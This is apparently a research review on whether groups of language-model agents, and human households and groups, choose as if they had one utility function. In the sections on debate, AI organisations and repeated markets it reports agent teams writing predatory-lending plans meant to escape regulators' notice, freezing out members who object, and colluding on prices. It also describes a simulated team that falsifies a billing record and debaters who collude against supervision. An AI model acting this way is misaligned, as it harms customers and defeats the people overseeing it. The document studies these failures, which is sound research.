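Debate can also lead a group to the wrong choice because facts get lost. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, in tasks such as hiring or buying property. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, while the facts that should have decided the matter were scattered among individual members. After discussion, a majority picked the better option in about 85 per cent of runs with Claude Mythos 5, but in only 17 to 36 per cent with the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. Utilities fitted to the weaker groups' choices would show a preference for the worse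 house, even though no member wanted a worse house. Researchers comparing a group with a single model therefore have to give both the same information and check that it reached whoever made the decision.

### Debate about moral dilemmas

In moral dilemmas, debaters' views move consistently in one direction, which would not happen if they only counted answers. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, six models rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how acceptable certain harmful acts were. In the solo condition, one copy of a model gave its reasons and a rating. In the group condition, two or three copies of the model discussed the case for six rounds, and then each gave a rating it expected nobody else to see.

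The groups were more willing to accept harm for the greater good in "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. The regression coefficient was 0.59, so being in a group multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. If a solo model rated 30 per cent of such acts at 5 or higher, a group member would rate about 44 per cent of them that high. Ratings did not change significantly in "impersonal" dilemmas, where the harm is indirect, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several. Separate estimates for each model ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1, where the effect was significant only in groups of three, to 1.65 for Gemma 3.

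The members gave their ratings individually, so no voting rule produced this shift. Something in the discussion changed how each copy answered afterwards. This happened in six models from four developers, so a quirk of one training run is an unlikely cause.

However, the group and solo conditions differed in more than the number of models. Group members read that the goal was "to come to a group consensus", and the solo prompt contained nothing similar. They also wrote and read several rounds of argument before the final rating, while the solo model wrote one. The instruction to agree could account for some of the change. Longer reflection could too, since the experiment had no condition in which a single model argued with itself for six rounds.

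A published transcript suggests how agreement might push ratings upward. Two copies of a model discuss a parent in wartime who must hand over one child to an enemy doctor or lose both. Their first six scores are 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. Each speaker praises the previous reply and adds another mitigating consideration, first coercion, then the need for empathy, then "moral resilience". Neither argues for a lower score. One transcript can't establish a mechanism, but the idea is easy to test by making the first speaker open with a 6. The arguments are probably responsible if the scores then climb further, and the opening score is probably responsible if they stay near 6 whatever the dilemma. The researchers propose assigning members' starting positions.

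If the groups had come to care more about total welfare, other measures of utilitarian thinking should have moved with the ratings. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale has two parts, which measure agreement that everyone's welfare counts equally and agreement that it can be right to harm some people in order to help more. A thoroughgoing utilitarian agrees with both. In all six models, group discussion was estimated to raise agreement with one part and lower it with the other, and in three models both effects were statistically significant. The paper's text reports that groups agreed more with impartial concern for everyone, but most of the figures for individual models are negative, so the comparison may be reversed in those figures.

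Another questionnaire measured concern for consequences separately from respect for moral rules. Llama 3.3 groups became more favourable to several kinds of action, including those with the worst overall results. This looks more like a general shift towards rating actions as acceptable than a new concern for the greater good. Such a shift should also have raised ratings in the impersonal dilemmas, unless these were already high, so it can't fully explain the results for every model.

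The shift is therefore well established for this procedure, but there is only weak evidence that it is a stable group preference. The ratings also can't show whether the group's preferences are cyclic, because rating acts one at a time always puts them in some order. A test of transitivity would have to make the group choose between pairs of acts.

### The naming game

Members of a debate usually see the whole discussion, but Flint et al. studied groups whose members only meet in pairs. In the naming game, two agents drawn at random from a population each say one of two words, such as "husband" or "wife". Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its own word and its partner's from its last five games. Nobody asks the agents to agree on a word across the population, but nearly all populations end up doing so.

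Flint et al. used eleven pairs of words and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ. Running a language model for every move would have taken too much computation. With two words and a memory of five games, an agent has only 1,365 possible states, so they recorded each model's probability of saying each word in every state and used these probabilities to simulate the agents. Running the language models directly gave very similar results.

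An individual's leaning here is the probability that an agent with an empty memory says a given word. The population's leaning is the share of runs that end in agreement on that word. In populations of 24, interaction changed individual leanings in three ways:

- It amplified them. With "American" and "Mexican", agents that began with a lean towards "Mexican" agreed on it more often than the lean alone would suggest.
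- It created them. Agents with no initial leaning between "White" and "African" tended to settle on "African".
- It reversed them. Single Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", and Llama populations settled on "gay".

A vote among independent copies can only do the first of these.

Population size mattered a great deal. The Llama reversal appeared only in populations of six or more. The table shows GPT-4o's results for "White" and "African", with the gap in Bradley–Terry scores that a researcher would fit to each result.

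| Number of agents | Share of runs that settle on "African" | Fitted gap in scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.720 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.981 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | no upper limit |

Above a certain size, every population that reaches agreement settles on the same word. That size was 2 for Llama with "short" and "tall", and around 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". A few combinations of model and word pair never reached agreement, such as large Llama populations with "old" and "young".

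Flint et al. attribute the effect of population size to chance. In a small population, a few early matches can decide the result, so the agents' opening moves matter most. In a large one, early luck doesn't spread far enough to do this, and the result depends on how agents respond to a mixed record of past games. An agent's opening move and its later responses can favour different options. For example, it might open with "straight" but switch to "gay" after a few mismatches more readily than it switches back. The standard theoretical model, in which each agent has a fixed leaning that ignores its memory, can amplify a leaning but never create or reverse one.

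The reversal should be read as agreement on a convention, not as a group wanting something its members don't. The points are the same whichever word wins, so settling on one is like settling which side of the road to drive on. The prompt also asks the model to predict, as an outside observer, what "Player 1" will say, so even the individual leanings are forecasts of someone's behaviour. The simulations produced the reversal from only the 1,365 probabilities measured on one model at a time, without adding anything at the level of the group.

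Researchers who predict a group's choices from its members' utilities will predict the wrong word for Llama if they measure the members only in a fresh conversation. They would need to measure how each member chooses after different histories, which is feasible for two words and five games but not for a week of teamwork. Groups can also choose differently even when their members start with similar preferences. All four models had nearly the same individual leaning between "her" and "his", yet Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

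The results may not carry over to richer settings. When Flint et al. let agents add short reasons for their words, populations still developed leanings that individuals lacked, and these still grew with population size, but whether reversals occur there remains to be tested. Each game also offers only two words, so a natural extension would be to test three words in pairs. Large populations could then produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in every run, and adding more runs would not remove it.

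Repeated games with conflicting interests can also shift joint choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list of offers. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports conformity and collusion-like coordination among agents that had no instructions to behave this way.

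Each seller's interest in its own profit is enough to explain the high prices, because over many rounds a price war costs every seller money. A utility function that rises with the market price would also describe these sellers quite well.

### Organisations against single agents

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that teams choose differently from single agents when something practical is at stake. They define an AI organisation as a set of agents that have different roles, communicate, and work towards a common goal. They gave organisations and single agents the same 12 tasks, each with a business goal that conflicted with an ethical one.

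Ten tasks went to a consultancy whose managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and produced a proposal for a client. Shen and colleagues modelled these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. The other two tasks went to a software team, which built either a news recommender that could gain views by promoting misinformation or a system that decided, on a limited budget, which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Language models graded the proposals on business value and how well they followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The software tasks had direct measures, such as the share of sepsis cases missed.

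With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. In one task, a regional bank wanted to make more money from consumer loans. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent's proposals scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organisation's scored 0.8 and 0.35. According to a shorter account of the study by Shen and colleagues, the single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, saying this would be predatory lending, and suggested programmes to improve customers' financial health. The organisation planned to identify customers in low-income postal areas and offer them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. It also planned to minimise attention from regulators.

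One can read this as a different trade-off between business and ethics. Suppose a chooser values a proposal at its business score plus w times its ethics score. The single agent's proposal is then worth 0.1 + w and the organisation's is worth 0.8 + 0.35w, so the single agent's is worth more only if w is above about 1.08. The single agent behaved as if it gave ethics more weight than the organisation did, although both used the same model.

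That reading assumes that the single agent and the organisation each considered both proposals. Perhaps the single agent never worked out the refinancing scheme, or the organisation never thought of a financial health programme. Shen and colleagues found that organisations explore a wider range of solutions, so the options probably did differ. A forced choice would separate the two explanations. Researchers could show both finished proposals, in both orders, to a single agent and to an organisation, and ask which one to send to the client. If the organisation then picked the health programme, its original refinancing scheme would reflect what its members had produced and passed on, and its weights might be no different from the single agent's.

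The transcripts suggest two causes. First, managers split the job into narrow parts, and concerns they left out of a part tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised ethical objections, but agents who searched the web or projected revenues did their part without considering the whole job. Most single agents that built the news recommender combined a language model with fixed safeguards, for example against headlines in capital letters, while nearly all the teams relied on a language model alone. A team that has lost sight of a constraint may act just like a team that gives it little weight, but a reminder of the constraint should change only the first team's behaviour.

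The second cause is a change in who had influence. Agents who ignored the ethical side left objectors' emails unanswered and then dropped the objectors from later messages. If the organisation's utility function is a weighted sum of its members', as in Harsanyi's theorem, this amounts to cutting the objectors' weights to zero as the work goes on. The final proposal then reflects the agents willing to write it. It would be odd to call this the organisation's stable preference, since requiring every member to read the final draft might change it. Adding reviewers may not be enough, though, as the simple forms of review that Shen and colleagues tried did not close the gap. In one software run, an agent that had written a balanced ranking system approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation.

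Single agents refused tasks more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this accounted for only 22 per cent of the difference between single agents and organisations in the consultancy tasks. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from organisations also judged those proposals less ethical, giving them an average of 0.38, against 0.72 for the single agents' proposals. Role-play isn't the obvious cause either, because the single consultancy agent also received the list of roles and had to imagine the colleagues' deliberations before it wrote.

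But the gap depended heavily on the model. The table gives the organisation's average score minus the single agent's, for two versions of Claude.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

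With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly vanished in the consultancy and in sepsis treatment but stayed the same for the news recommender. Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps as large as Opus 4.1's, while GPT-4.1 had them in only some scenarios. GPT-4.1 also scored low on ethics when it worked alone, so its score had less room to fall.

Organisations don't have a general preference for profit. A general preference should have persisted when the model changed and appeared in more of the GPT results. The trade-off changed only for particular models in particular kinds of work. Shen and colleagues conclude only that good behaviour in a single agent doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a team, and some cases are enough to support that.

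A smaller simulation shows how narrow roles can distort a group's choices even when no agent has a reason to cheat. In Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, five agents with jobs such as finance controller and head of engineering handle a service failure at an important customer. Each gives a shortened account of the cause in terms that suit its job, and the next agent builds on that account. In the fifth round, all five receive conclusive evidence of what happened, but none revises the record. The company's billing system ends up showing the outage clock as stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to trigger a credit for the customer. A single agent in the same scenario kept the record accurate.

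According to the essay, the agents stayed honest in earlier scenarios, and the author kept adjusting the set-up until the effect appeared. The result therefore shows that such drift can happen, but not how often. A utility function fitted to the team's record-keeping would include a preference for underpaying the customer, even though no agent seems to have pursued that goal.

### Groups with and without a leader

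Many teams have a leader who assigns the work or makes the final decision. Few experiments vary only the presence of a leader, so it is still mostly unknown whether having one changes what the group chooses.

In simulations published in November 2026, Zhu and colleagues rebuilt a foreign policy experiment in which people had decided alone, in groups of equals, or in groups where advisers counselled a leader. The human study had 406 groups of equals and 365 groups with a leader. Zhu and colleagues replaced each participant with a GPT-4o agent whose persona came from the original survey. The agents discussed the problem in a shared chat, and each then recorded a private decision.

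In one task, the number of deaths in a military incident varied, and the agents judged whether the other country had acted on purpose. Human groups of equals suspected hostile intent more when more people died, but the simulated groups of equals showed no clear effect. In groups with a leader, the simulated and human results agreed. Zhu and colleagues warn against concluding that the leader made the difference, because they estimated each effect within one kind of group and never tested whether the effects differed between the two kinds. An effect that is clear in one kind of group and unclear in another may be about the same size in both.

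The groups of equals also used their median answer as the group's choice, while the groups with a leader used the leader's answer. A median limits the influence of unusual members, whereas a leader's answer reflects all of one agent's quirks. Since the simulation recorded every member's decision, researchers could take the median in the groups with a leader too. Any difference between that median and the leader's answer would come from the decision rule, and any difference that remained between the two kinds of group when both used the median would have to come from the roles and the discussion.

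On one task, members of groups with a leader still disagreed noticeably after discussion, so the rule could matter a good deal there. It is unclear how much advisers contribute to a leader's choice. In some transcripts, leaders seem to have kept their original positions while the advisers reworked the details. Having each leader answer alone first would show how often advice changed the decision.

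In other experiments, hierarchy had little effect, though none measured preferences directly. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies that varied in size, roles and lines of communication, and found that structure had only small effects. Hierarchies scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. The share of agents told to ignore ethics mattered more. Anthropic had swarms of agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours, and in one version the prompt made one agent the chief executive. Neither that prompt nor another that assigned types of team made much difference, and the games were bad in every version.

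The team of one lead and 999 helpers that reproduced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem provides little evidence about what groups choose, because people chose its goal. Martin reports that the software running the team sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going, so the team's persistence over more than a day is not clear evidence that it had made the goal its own. Researchers would have to run the team without the reminders to find out whether it would have persisted anyway.

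In another task from the simulations of foreign-policy groups, agents chose between a safe and a risky response to an epidemic, with the results described either as lives saved or as lives lost. Single agents, groups of equals and groups with a leader all made riskier choices when the results were described as losses, and so did people. The wording should make no difference to a chooser whose utilities depend only on how many people live. Neither discussion nor a leader removed the effect, so a utility function fitted to either kind of group under one wording would mispredict some of its choices under the other.

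## Tests of single-utility behaviour in households and human groups

Economists had to analyse choices made by groups long before language models existed. Spending surveys usually record what a household bought but not which member wanted it, and researchers often analysed the purchases as if each household were one person.

That assumption is the unitary model. The household has one utility function and buys the best basket it can afford. In the collective model, each member has their own utility function, and the only assumption about how they settle disagreements is that the outcome is efficient: no other affordable choice would make one member better off without making another worse off. Under standard conditions, an efficient couple acts as if it maximised

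w u₁(x₁) + (1 − w) u₂(x₂),

where x₁ and x₂ are what each member consumes and w is the first member's influence. This resembles Harsanyi's weighted sum, except that w may change with prices or with who earns the money. If w never changes, the couple has a single utility function after all. The two models therefore come apart only when influence shifts.

Under the unitary model, only the household's total income matters, a property economists call income pooling. Moving \$100 of earnings from one partner to the other should therefore leave what the household buys unchanged. In the collective model, the transfer may change w, the relative weight on the partners' utilities, and so change what the household buys.

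The other prediction concerns prices. Suppose the household receives just enough extra money to offset each price rise. With one utility function, a small rise in the price of coffee then changes purchases of tea by as much as an equal rise in the price of tea changes purchases of coffee. For an efficient couple, the effect of the price of good j on purchases of good i is instead

Sᵢⱼ = Σᵢⱼ + aᵢbⱼ,

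where Σ is symmetric, bⱼ is how much that price shifts the balance of influence, and aᵢ is how much such a shift changes purchases of good i. The couple may break the symmetry, but only in this restricted way, because everything has to pass through the single number w.

### Singles and couples

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-household Allocations*, tested these predictions on Canadian spending surveys. Symmetry failed for two-person households but not for people living alone. Income pooling also failed for the couples. The data did not contradict any of the collective model's restrictions.

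This result is persuasive because singles did not show the same violations. The test relied on a particular formula for demand, and a wrong formula can produce false violations, but it would probably have produced them for singles too. The collective model's success is weaker evidence because that model allows more patterns of demand than the unitary model does.

Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, uses purchases of three goods in three periods to test whether researchers can learn the preferences of each partner in a couple from people who live alone. For a given couple, single man and single woman, the test is whether the couple's purchases would be efficient if the partners had the preferences that the two singles revealed. Of about 2.1 million possible combinations of purchase patterns, only 2,996 pass. Hubner then checks whether some mixture of those 2,996 could produce the patterns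 seen among couples, single men and single women.

The Dutch data, which cover 605 couples and 463 singles, clearly reject stable preferences, as do the data for four of six subgroups defined by age and education. The Russian and Spanish results are less convincing, because only two of ten Russian tests reject stable preferences at the 5 per cent level and the Spanish samples contain between 4 and 15 singles each. Results for goods that partners share, such as housing, are also less clear. Even the Dutch rejection doesn't show that anyone's tastes changed on moving in with a partner, because people with certain tastes may be more likely to stay single.

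This matters for predicting a group's choices from utilities fitted to its members' choices outside the group. If the prediction fails, the reason may be that the members' preferences change inside the group, rather than that the group has preferences of its own. Hubner never observed the same person in both situations. Researchers can observe the same language model in both, and can assign models to groups at random.

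### The generalized axiom and the efficiency index

A test for a single utility function doesn't need a demand formula. Suppose a household spends \$12 a week on coffee and tea at a shop that sells fractions of a bag. In week 1 a bag of coffee costs \$4 and a bag of tea costs \$3, and in week 2 the prices are swapped. One member drinks only coffee and the other only tea, and the coffee drinker's influence determines the share of the money spent on coffee.

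| Share spent on coffee, week 1 then week 2 | Week 1 basket | Week 2 basket | Cost of each basket at the other week's prices | Passes the axiom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, then 50% | 1.5 coffee, 2 tea | 2 coffee, 1.5 tea | \$12.50 | yes |
| 80%, then 20% | 2.4 coffee, 0.8 tea | 0.8 coffee, 2.4 tea | \$10.40 | no |
| 20%, then 80% | 0.6 coffee, 3.2 tea | 3.2 coffee, 0.6 tea | \$14.60 | yes |

In the second row, the household bought the first basket when it could have had the second for \$10.40, and a week later it did the reverse. This violates the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Basket X beats basket Y if the household bought X when Y cost no more. The axiom requires that if X beats Y, directly or through a chain of other baskets, the household never bought Y when X was strictly cheaper.

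Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy this axiom if and only if some well-behaved utility function makes every purchase the best affordable one. Finding such a function amounts to finding a utility Uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ for each purchase, so that for every pair

Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ(cost of basket i at prices j − amount spent on basket j).

The second row gives U₁ ≤ U₂ − 1.6λ₂ and U₂ ≤ U₁ − 1.6λ₁. Each utility would have to be lower than the other, so no solution exists.

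Real shoppers often break the axiom slightly, and the critical cost efficiency index measures by how much. A rejected basket counts as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the household spent, and the index is the largest e at which the violations disappear. In the second row, the index is 10.40/12, or 0.87. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* that with an index of 0.95, some utility function ranks each chosen basket above everything more than 5 per cent cheaper.

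Choi, Kariv and colleagues interpret the gap between the index and 1 as an upper bound on the share of income that a person wastes through inconsistency. This interpretation needs care for a household, which can waste money even when both members' preferences are consistent. The two members would have paid \$20.80 instead of \$24 if they had bought the same two baskets in the opposite order, although neither could have gained in either week without the other losing. The waste came from their failure to make a deal across the two weeks.

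The third row is a bigger problem for detecting a divided household. Influence shifts as much as in the second row, but the purchases pass the single-utility test perfectly and look like those of one shopper who buys whatever is cheap.

### Why passing is weak evidence

A household that chose its spending shares at random would pass this two-week test 82 per cent of the time. It fails only if it spends more than four sevenths of its money on coffee in week 1 and more than four sevenths on tea in week 2, and the chance of both is 3/7 × 3/7, or 18 per cent. If any index of at least 0.9 counted as a pass, 93 per cent of random households would pass.

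In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) get the same 82 per cent in their two-budget example, and about 95 per cent with a third good. They prove that for a fixed number of purchases, the share of possible behaviour that passes approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. A violation requires spending to lean towards particular goods, and random spending over many goods is usually spread too evenly to produce one. With ten purchases, at least nine goods and price variation modelled on grocery data, random choices pass more than 90 per cent of the time.

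Seror (2026) warns in *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* that choices pooled from people with different preferences can pass a test for a single utility function. In one simulation, one shopper always spends 20 per cent of the budget on the first of two goods, and another always spends 80 per cent. Seror pooled one purchase from each, made at random prices, and tested the two purchases as if one person had made both. They broke the axiom in fewer than 9 per cent of draws.

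The figure is so low because a violation is possible in at most a quarter of the draws. Both shoppers have the same budget. Half the time, both goods are more expensive for one shopper than for the other, which rules out a violation. In half of the remaining cases, each shopper faces the lower price for their favourite good, as in the third row of the table, and the pair's choices are again consistent with a single utility function. In many of the other draws, the prices differ by the wrong amounts to produce a violation.

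Seror found similar results with real purchases. When the test pooled one month's groceries from each of two American households, the pair passed 99 per cent of the time on average, but with five months from each, they passed 69 per cent of the time. Seror also sorted simulated shoppers into sets whose pooled purchases pass the test. With one purchase each, shoppers with the same tastes ended up in the same set 1.07 times as often as shoppers with different tastes. With 25 purchases each, the ratio was more than 500.

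Single people fail the test too, so failing it is not good evidence of several choosers either. In an experiment on investment choices, Hammond (2012) found that only 49 per cent of subjects' choices satisfied the axiom exactly. In Hubner's Dutch data, 18 per cent of the singles broke it with just three purchases. A person's score also carries over poorly between settings. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between 1,055 supermarket customers' consistency in investment choices and their consistency in food shopping. A group and its members therefore have to be compared on the same task.

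### Are human groups more consistent?

Most experiments that compare groups with individuals use gambles. Many people take \$3,000 for certain over an 80 per cent chance of \$4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of \$4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of \$3,000. The second choice is the first with both chances divided by four, so someone who maximises expected utility should pick the same amount both times. *Are Groups More (or Less) Consistent Than Individuals?* (1999) reports that pairs who had to agree on an answer were inconsistent in almost the same pattern as individuals. Taking part in a pair also made individuals hardly any more consistent in their own choices.

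Sadrieh (1999) likewise found almost no sign that teams obeyed expected utility theory better than individuals did. But the teams earned more expected value at lower total risk, so doing better at the task evidently doesn't require having one stable set of preferences. The review *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* concludes that groups follow standard game-theoretic predictions more often than individuals and are less prone to biases.

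Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2016) separated the effect of discussion from the effect of the voting rule. In some tasks, one option was better because it was at least as likely as the other to pay any given amount or more. Groups chose the worse option less often than individuals did, and both discussion and the voting rule affected their choices. In tasks that were a matter of judgement, only the voting rule had an effect. When discussion affected choices, it always made them more rational, whereas voting did so only sometimes.

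A majority vote can make a group inconsistent even when most of its members are consistent. In the two questions about \$3,000 and \$4,000, suppose one member picks the \$3,000 option both times, another picks the \$4,000 option both times, and the third makes the usual switch from \$3,000 to \$4,000. The majority then picks \$3,000 in the first question and \$4,000 in the second.

None of these results uses the efficiency index. *Collective Rationality* (Cai, 2025) is a registered experiment that would use it. In the design, 320 people divide points between two accounts at 25 exchange rates, first alone and then in groups of three or five. In the group stage, each member also makes a private choice before every discussion, which helps control for the possibility that people become more consistent simply with practice. The registration gives no results.

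### From households to groups of models

The reasoning about influence applies directly to groups of models. Testing each member alone serves the same purpose as Browning and Chiappori's tests of single people.

Low statistical power is also a problem for tests that don't involve budgets. Seror also analysed people's choices between two gambles, and a single answer from one person was compatible with a single answer from another 96 per cent of the time. The test is even weaker with forced choices between unrelated outcomes, because single answers from two members can contradict each other only if both answered the same question, and a cycle needs at least three answers. A group that passes may not have answered enough overlapping questions, much like the divided group whose choices one utility function fitted almost perfectly.

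Other parts of the method don't transfer. A shopper who picks one basket turns down every other basket on the budget line, so one purchase reveals more than a model's choice between two options, such as a kayak and ten dollars. The efficiency index has no counterpart without prices, because there is no way to measure in money how bad a contradictory answer is.

Divisible goods also allow compromise, while forced choices between unrelated outcomes don't. In a forced choice between two outcomes, either answer is efficient if the members disagree, so efficiency rules out an answer only when every member prefers the other one. In the invented example, the group preferred the athlete's record to the new species even though every member ranked them the other way. That choice would violate even the collective model, unless discussion had changed the members' preferences.

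Researchers could reintroduce budgets by asking a team to divide 100 hours between two projects at varying rates of return. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes similar tasks for single language models and recommends keeping the model in one role throughout each batch. Andrews describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 had an average efficiency index above 0.997 in each of four kinds of budget task, better than people in comparable experiments. Those tasks had only two goods and relatively few budgets. Andrews also cites Wen's finding that a model's choices broke the axiom more often when it was assigned an expert role, such as economist. A team whose members have different roles might therefore score below a single model even if its members never disagree about the goal.

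## Tests of collective agency by intervention and information flow

Economists could tell couples from people living alone because prices and incomes varied in their surveys. If every household had faced the same prices on the same income, economists could not have detected shifts in influence between partners from their purchases. Forced-choice experiments mostly lack this variation, because the group's members, instructions and circumstances stay the same. One utility function may then fit the answers well but fail when any of these changes.

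Jørgensen and colleagues define a group as a collective agent to the degree that a simple model of the group as pursuing a single utility function predicts how its behaviour changes when someone alters the members' preferences or circumstances.

### Causal games and causal abstraction

A causal game is a diagram of decisions, chance events and payoffs, with arrows from causes to effects. The version that Jørgensen and colleagues use has a second layer, which records how each part works. For a player, this is its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Arrows in the second layer show which policies would change if something else changed. A player is an agent with a given utility function if its policy always adapts in the way that function requires. Usually the policy must be a best response, meaning one that brings the highest expected utility given what everyone else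 does.

Causal abstraction compares a detailed game with a simpler one. It requires a way to translate outcomes, such as a thousand votes into one national decision, and interventions, such as new preferences among the voters into a new utility function for the country. The simple game is a valid abstraction if, whenever an intervention in the detailed game leads to some outcome, the translated intervention in the simple game leads to the translated outcome.

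For example, suppose that in the actor-critic system, action 1 leads to state X with probability 0.8 and action 0 does so with probability 0.3. Otherwise the system ends up in state Y. State X gives a reward with probability 0.9 and state Y with probability 0.1. An accurate critic scores action 1 at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and action 0 at 0.34, so the actor picks action 1. If someone swaps the two reward probabilities, the scores become 0.26 and 0.66, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that maximised reward would have made the same choices as this system in both cases.

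Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the match holds for all values of these probabilities if the critic's predictions are exact, so the pair counts as one agent that maximises reward. The simple game leaves out the critic, so it can't be used to predict what happens if someone tampers with the critic alone.

Sharing a goal is not enough to make a group one agent. In another of their examples, two players with the same goal each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 1 point if they both choose 0, 2 points if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. If both currently choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can stay there indefinitely. A single agent in control of both choices would always pick 1 and 1, so the pair fails the test under best response. It passes if each player chooses assuming that the other will adapt. Copies of one language model could get stuck in the same way.

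Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that if the policies of the parts never respond to anything, the whole can be an agent only in a trivial sense, as long as the simple game keeps all the information the parts' decisions depend on. How this applies to language models is debatable, because their weights usually stay fixed after training. A researcher would have to decide whether a new prompt changes a model's policy or is only a new input to the same policy.

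### Five countries and a thousand citizens

To measure degrees of collective agency, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

U = aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the total for all five, and a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. The interventions lower a for individual citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. The votes then settle at an equilibrium, where nobody gains by voting differently.

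The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form, with its own constants A, B and D. Its best response is

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q,

so a country pollutes less when the world total is higher. A neural network learned to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into a new value of A/B for each country. It trained on 1,000 sets of changes, and the researchers tested it on 500 new ones. The baseline ignores the changes and always predicts the pollution that would have occurred without them.

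| Voting rule | How a country sets its pollution | Error, single-agent model | Error, baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Citizens report their utilities, and the level with the highest total wins | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median | The middle one of the citizens' preferred levels wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random citizen | One citizen, drawn by lot, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

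Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, citizens also make or receive payments that remove any advantage from misreporting their utilities. The country then maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem with equal weights. That sum has the same form as each citizen's utility, so the single-agent model is exactly right by construction. The remaining 5 per cent of the error comes from estimation, so 95 per cent measures how well the method can do when the answer is known.

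The result for median voting is more informative, because it was not guaranteed. It probably depends on the kind of question. Citizens disagree only about the best point on a single scale, which keeps majority votes free of cycles. A panel that votes on kayaks, carbon taxes and new species has no such scale. Group size may matter too. The error fell by 93 per cent in the largest country, which had 412 citizens, but by 78 per cent in one with 107, and most groups of language models have far fewer members than either.

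The failure under the random-citizen rule shows that single decisions are unpredictable, but it leaves open whether the average decision responds as a single agent's would. Most of the variation comes from which citizen is drawn, so even the baseline's error is nearly four times as large as under the other rules. No model could predict the draw from the citizens' preferences, and even perfect knowledge of the average response would probably have beaten the baseline only slightly. A Thurstonian fit treats the same variation as noise in one chooser's utilities, so a group that lets a randomly picked member decide can do well on that fit and badly on this test.

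Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, and they acknowledge that the assumed form of the utility function may not suit every voting rule. The freedom of the neural network seems a more serious problem. Rearranging the formula for a country's best response gives

A/B = 2(q + (D/B)Q).

For any five pollution levels, some set of values for A/B reproduces them exactly. The network produces one such value per country and can use the preferences of all 1,000 citizens, so the single-agent model hardly restricts what the network can predict. A network that predicted pollution directly, without utility functions, might have done just as well, but the researchers report no such comparison. The low errors therefore show mainly that pollution depends on the citizens' preferences in a way that a network can learn.

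A stricter version would let each country's A/B depend only on its own citizens. Changes abroad could then have an effect only through the country's utility function. Comparing the single-agent model with a rival would also help. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes an earlier test, by Orseau and colleagues, that calculates the probability that a system is better described as an "agent" than as a "device".

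The simulation contains no language models, though Jørgensen and colleagues discuss how the framework might apply to them. For example, some proposals for supervising AI rely on two models that debate and expose each other's errors. If the debaters colluded, they would in effect be one agent, and the supervision could fail.

A test of a panel of language models could use Harsanyi's theorem, which makes the group's utility a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Researchers would instruct one member so as to raise its utility for one option, such as a kayak, then question that member alone to check the size of the change. If all the utilities are on a common scale and the member's weight is 0.2, a rise of 1 should raise the group's utility for the kayak by 0.2 and leave its other utilities unchanged. Researchers would use some of these changes to estimate the weights and the rest to test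 them.

### Measures of goal-directedness

Several tests of whether a single system pursues a goal also require its circumstances to vary. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at either end. The paper's measure is how much assuming that the mouse wants the cheese improves predictions of its behaviour. The prediction rule gives options with higher utility a higher probability, and one adjustable number sets how strictly the mouse follows its utility. For two options, this rule is the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model.

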